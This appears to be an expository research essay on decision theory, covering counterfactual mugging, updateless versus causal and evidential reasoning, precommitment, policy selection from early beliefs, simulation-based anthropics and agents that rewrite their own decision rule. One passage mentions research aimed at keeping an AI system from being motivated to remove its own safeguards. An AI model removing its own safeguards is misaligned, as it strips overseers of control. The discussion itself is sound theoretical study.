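The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a predictor who never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent first hears about the game when Omega says that the coin has landed tails and asks for the $100.

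Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of zero. After the coin lands tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, while UDT recommends paying.

Nesov adds that the agent will never meet Omega again. The agent has no earlier rounds to learn from and will never see the $10,000 whatever it does, so it can only reason from the description of the game.

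Suppose instead that the game lasts 1,000 rounds, Omega examines the agent's current policy in each round, and the coin lands heads in half of the rounds.

| Policy | Average in heads rounds | Average in tails rounds | Average in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A learner that scores whole policies will come to pay. It could pay whenever asked for 20 rounds and refuse for the next 20, and it would almost certainly see enough heads to notice that paying earns more. A learner that scores each act given what it had observed when it chose will come to refuse, because it counts only the tails rounds, where paying loses an average of $100. The heads rounds don't affect its scores because it makes no choice in them.

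Both learners calculate their averages correctly. They differ over whether a choice made on tails should get credit for what happens on heads, and updateless theories differ from CDT and EDT on the same question.

Repetition can give an agent a more ordinary reason to pay. The wiki reports Yudkowsky's argument that one should pay in a repeated game to improve one's chance of winning the $10,000 next time, and notes that CDT seems to recommend this too. Even counting only the next round, paying the $100 is worthwhile if it raises by more than two percentage points the chance that Omega will reward the agent if the next coin lands heads. But an agent that pays for this reason is investing in later rounds, which it can do without disregarding anything it has seen.

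Always paying can be the better policy even without lucky rounds to raise its average. In a symmetric version of the game, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 in every round, and one that never pays gains nothing. A learner that keeps separate records for heads and tails, and experiments with each separately, will still come to refuse. On heads, the $10,000 depends on what it would have done on tails, so paying looks $100 worse than refusing. On tails, paying looks worse for the same reason.

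Another objection, from a reader of Nesov's post, is that there might also be a "No-mega" who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. With these prizes, paying is the better policy unless more than about a third of the agent's encounters with the two are with No-mega. The agent could estimate that share if it met both often, but would have to guess if it met Omega only once.

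### Precommitment

In the comments on Finnveden's post, Kosoy doubted that an agent could even learn how Omega decides whom to reward. Omega's rule depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that did not arise, and she found it unclear how anyone could learn this from observation.

An agent that always pays receives $10,000 on heads and is asked for $100 on tails. It would see the same thing if Omega gave $10,000 to everyone on heads. To tell the two possibilities apart, it would have to compare heads rounds in which it would have paid with heads rounds in which it would have refused, but a record of acts and observations does not show which rounds are which. Kosoy's incomplete models can handle repeated XOR blackmail, but she said that they could not express Omega's rule.

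Her remedy is to let the agent commit to paying before the toss. Committing is an act, so the agent can record it and notice that heads brings $10,000 only when it has committed. Even a learner that reasons like a CDT agent could discover this. The learner that fixed its policy for 20 rounds at a time was committing in much the same way. Experience can teach an agent to commit before the coin lands, but it does not give an agent that has already seen tails without committing a reason to pay.

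Demski worried that an agent with this power would make foolish commitments before it had learned much about the world, and suffer for them forever. Kosoy replied that commitments would have to expire. Demski suggested that the agent could set a time limit when it commits, or a date by which it will choose the limit. He still hoped for a scheme that had no arbitrary cutoff and avoided commitment races, in which each agent hurries to commit first so that the others have to give way.

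Kosoy was also not convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to handle counterfactual mugging. She thought an agent that expected to face such games might want to create a successor that could precommit.

### Choosing a policy from early beliefs

An agent may not need explicit commitments if it can consult an earlier state of its own beliefs. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, describes an agent that uses logical induction, so its credences improve as it does more computing. It makes its nth decision in two stages:

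1. It takes the beliefs it had reached after f(n) steps of reasoning, where f(n) is much smaller than n, and chooses the policy that those beliefs rate most highly.
2. It continues reasoning to step n and gives the results to the chosen policy, which selects an act.

If f(n) is the natural logarithm of n, the agent chooses its policy for the millionth decision with the beliefs it had at about step 14. The policy can use everything the agent has worked out by step 1,000,000, but those early beliefs determine how it uses that knowledge.

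Omega could replace the coin with a mathematical question, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even. If the agent's early beliefs leave the answer uncertain, a policy of paying looks best, and the agent will pay even after working out that it lost. Demski argues that an agent using the same method refuses XOR blackmail and takes one box when the predictor has less computing power than the agent.

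This agent can learn from experience which policies do well, because it occasionally tries a policy at random and its early beliefs improve as f(n) grows. But someone has to choose f. If f grows quickly, the early beliefs may already settle the digit of pi, and the agent will refuse to pay. If f grows slowly, the agent will spend a long time using very poor beliefs to choose policies. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it offers no principle for choosing f. He also thinks it fails in the Troll Bridge problem, however slowly f grows.

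Richard Ngo, commenting on the post, suggested adding a stage in which even earlier beliefs decide how to use the early ones. Martín Soto replied that extra stages leave the trade-off in place. To know exactly which information to disregard, an agent would have to think through all the information, and by then it would already have taken that information into account. Without doing that, it would need lucky starting beliefs.

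The agent could try to learn f by testing several versions and keeping the most profitable. In the game with the digit of pi, a fast-growing f saves the agent $100 whenever the digit goes against it and costs it $10,000 whenever the digit goes in its favor. The agent would have to decide whether to count both kinds of round, which is the same problem it had with the coin.

### Two versions of EDT

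Looking at whole policies does not by itself make an agent updateless. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, show that EDT splits into two theories when an agent makes several choices in a row. The theories use different probabilities for what the agent will observe next:

Action version: P(next observation | history, next act)

Policy version: P(next observation | history, next act and all later planned acts)

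CDT does not split in this way. A CDT agent treats its future acts as set from outside, so they give it no evidence about the present.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the split with a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent has a 50% chance of being infected, which would lower its utility by 10. A doctor can remove the parasite for a fee of 4. If the agent does not see the doctor, it may meet a kitten, and petting the kitten adds 1. Infected people are more likely to pet kittens, so the agent would leave the kitten alone under both versions of EDT.

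Under the policy version, the agent's plan not to pet a kitten is already evidence that the agent is healthy, even if it never meets one. By the paper's calculation, skipping the doctor is worth about −3.5, which is better than paying the fee of 4, so the agent forgoes treatment. Under the action version, the agent gets this evidence only when it meets a kitten and leaves it alone. Skipping the doctor is then worth about −4.3, so the agent goes to the doctor.

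Another of their examples tests whether the policy version makes an agent updateless. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. The CDT column assumes the agent initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty.

| Plan | EDT, action version | EDT, policy version | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
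| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Under the policy version, looking and then taking one box is as good as not looking. But the agent would not carry out this plan, because once it had seen the million, it would take both boxes. Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent would still want to follow later, so under either version the agent takes one box without looking.

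The agent cannot avoid the information this way in Omega's game, because Omega announces the result of the toss before the agent can refuse to hear it. Both versions of EDT take the history as given. After tails, neither paying nor refusing to pay is evidence that the agent will receive $10,000, so both recommend refusing to pay.

### CDT for an agent that may be a simulation

A CDT agent can sometimes reach the updateless choice while taking everything it observes into account. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from the idea that Newcomb's predictor might make its forecast by simulating the agent. If the simulation is good enough, an agent facing the boxes cannot tell whether it is real or simulated.

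Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 in expectation, even under CDT.

The method also works with a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. Such a predictor might toss a coin, simulate the agent if it lands tails, and otherwise decide at random whether to fill the box. Philosophers disagree about what credence the agent should then give to being the simulation. Some say 1/4, because the coin is fair and on tails the agent could be either of two copies. Others say 1/3, because one in three of the expected copies is simulated. One-boxing is better by about $249,000 on the first view and about $333,000 on the second.

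Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that if the predictors and similar agents in a problem respond smoothly to the agent's probabilities of choosing each act, there are beliefs of this kind under which the policy that was best in advance is ratifiable for a CDT agent. The proof uses the fact that an act's causal effects, added up over all the places where the agent might be, match the slope of the policy's expected utility.

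In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, for example, the clear box holds 5 and the opaque box may hold 10. The policy's earnings rise with p, the probability of one-boxing, at a slope of 5. A CDT agent that gives equal credence to being real and being simulated calculates an advantage of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for one-boxing. This has the right sign but is half the true slope, because the agent averages over two places it might be.

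The best policy may not be the only ratifiable one. In a variant of the twin prisoner's dilemma, Cooper and colleagues have the twin decide twice, with no memory of the first time. A CDT agent with these beliefs could settle on cooperating about 88% of the time, which is the best policy. It could also settle on never cooperating, or on cooperating about 36% of the time, which is the worst policy. Cooper and colleagues also prove that if responses can jump suddenly, no reasonable theory about where the agent might be will always make the best policy ratifiable.

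Their main results assume that the agent observes the same thing wherever it acts. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* extends the idea to an agent that can see the million, and argues that this agent would leave the $1,000 whether it follows CDT or EDT. Even a small credence that it is in a simulation is enough, because the million is a thousand times the $1,000 it gives up.

The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging if Omega simulates the agent after heads to find out whether it would pay on tails. An agent that hears "tails" might be that simulation. If it gives this a credence of one half, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss. The agent pays because it doubts that the coin really landed tails, so it would refuse if it were certain that it was the real agent. It also has to care about the real agent's money.

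An agent could learn from experience that predictors use simulations, perhaps by inspecting how they work. But it could not tell from its own record whether it was being simulated now, since an accurate simulation would have the same memories of losing $100.

### Agents that rewrite their own rule

An agent that can change its decision theory may choose an updateless rule for its future self. Yudkowsky (2010) makes an early version of this argument in *Timeless Decision Theory*. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem would prefer to change its rule before the prediction, because the change would cause the predictor to fill the box. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a CDT agent would pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes, because signing leaves it with $700,000, compared with an expected $501,000 otherwise.

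An EDT agent has no use for that contract, but it would want a different one in Newcomb's Soda, a problem Yudkowsky describes. Experimenters give each person one of two sodas at random, without saying which. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it later receives $1,000,000. The other creates a desire for vanilla. Anyone who eats vanilla also receives $1,000. Before drinking, an EDT agent would like to bind itself to eat vanilla, since a promise made at that point is no evidence about which soda it will get. After drinking, it would choose chocolate, because wanting chocolate is evidence that it will receive the $1,000,000.

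Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a CDT agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and will face Newcomb's problem at 9 a.m. If the predictor will scan the agent's brain at 8, the agent's new rule can affect the prediction, so the agent wants its future self to take one box. If the predictor scanned the agent's brain at 6, the agent thinks nothing it does now can affect the prediction, so it wants its future self to take both. The predictor may be just as accurate in both cases, because the 6 a.m. scan can reveal how the agent will rewrite itself.

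The same cutoff applies to copies. Under its new rule, the agent cooperates with a copy made after 7 a.m. and defects against one made before. The agent does not need to list the problems in advance, since a general rule about when the correlation arose covers them all. Arbital calls this rule "Son-of-CDT".

Arbital treats an agent's wish to replace its own decision theory as a sign that the theory is flawed. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent might pay an assistant $100 to stand by with a gun and force the agent to take one box. But if the prediction had already been made when the agent had to choose, it would pay another $100 to send the assistant away. Arbital prefers a theory such as FDT, under which an agent would not need to restrain its future self.

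Schwarz, who defends CDT, accepts that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But he says this turns their future self into an automaton that carries out a plan without making a decision. On this view, CDT can be right about what to choose even if it also recommends giving up the power to choose.

A theory that an agent would want to keep could still be a bad one. Arbital gives the example of "Alphabetical Decision Theory", which always picks the first option in alphabetical order and so would choose itself over CDT. Demski's *Understanding Trust* (2025) studies which properties of an agent survive when it modifies itself, and sketches results for several versions of UDT. Demski wants stability so that an AI system will not be motivated to remove its own safeguards. That is a good reason to want it, but it does not show that a stable rule is correct.

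### Whether different starting points lead to the same rule

If agents that started with different theories all rewrote themselves to follow the same one, the starting theory would matter less. Their new rules agree about many future problems but disagree about predictions and observations from before the change. The table compares the rules that CDT and EDT agents would choose at 7 a.m. with the rule of an agent that has been updateless from the start. It assumes that the EDT agent treats its choice of rule as evidence about earlier predictions.

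| Problem faced at 9 a.m. | Started with CDT | Started with EDT | Started with UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, scan at 8 | One-box | One-box | One-box |
| Newcomb's problem, scan at 6 | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| Counterfactual mugging, scan and toss at 8 | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, agent saw tails at 6 | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The agent that started with CDT can lose money because of this. Suppose a blackmailer copied its program at 6 a.m. and will decide at 8 whether to threaten $1,500 of damage unless it pays him $1,000. He will make the threat only if he can predict from the copy that the agent will pay after rewriting itself. When the CDT agent chooses its new rule at 7, it reasons that the choice cannot change his copy. Paying would save it $500 if a threat came, so it chooses a rule that pays, and he threatens it. The agent that started with EDT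 treats choosing a rule that refuses as evidence that he will foresee the refusal and make no threat.

More experience would not lead the two agents to the same rule. The one that started with CDT might see the other repeatedly collect a million dollars from predictors who had scanned them both at 6 a.m. It would have expected this, and would still think that changing its rule now could not affect those predictions. If it could rewrite itself again at noon, it would change how it responds to predictions based on scans made after noon, but not to those based on the 6 a.m. scans.

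Revising early reduces the disagreement but does not remove it. As Cooper and colleagues note, if a predictor bases its forecast on a person's DNA at birth, CDT recommends two-boxing from any point of view after the person is born. Similarly, if the distant agents in the evidentialist's wager resemble the agent because of facts settled before it existed, no rule that a CDT agent adopts will take their choices into account.

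Revising early also has a drawback, as a slow-growing f did. An agent that fixes its policy at 7 a.m. ranks policies by what it knows at 7 a.m., and one that fixed its policy at birth would have to rely on the credences it was born with. In a single counterfactual mugging, paying is the better policy only if the initial credence in heads is above about 1%. An updateless agent that started with a lower credence would refuse to pay Omega, even if it had since learned that the coin was fair, unless its original policy was to use that information.
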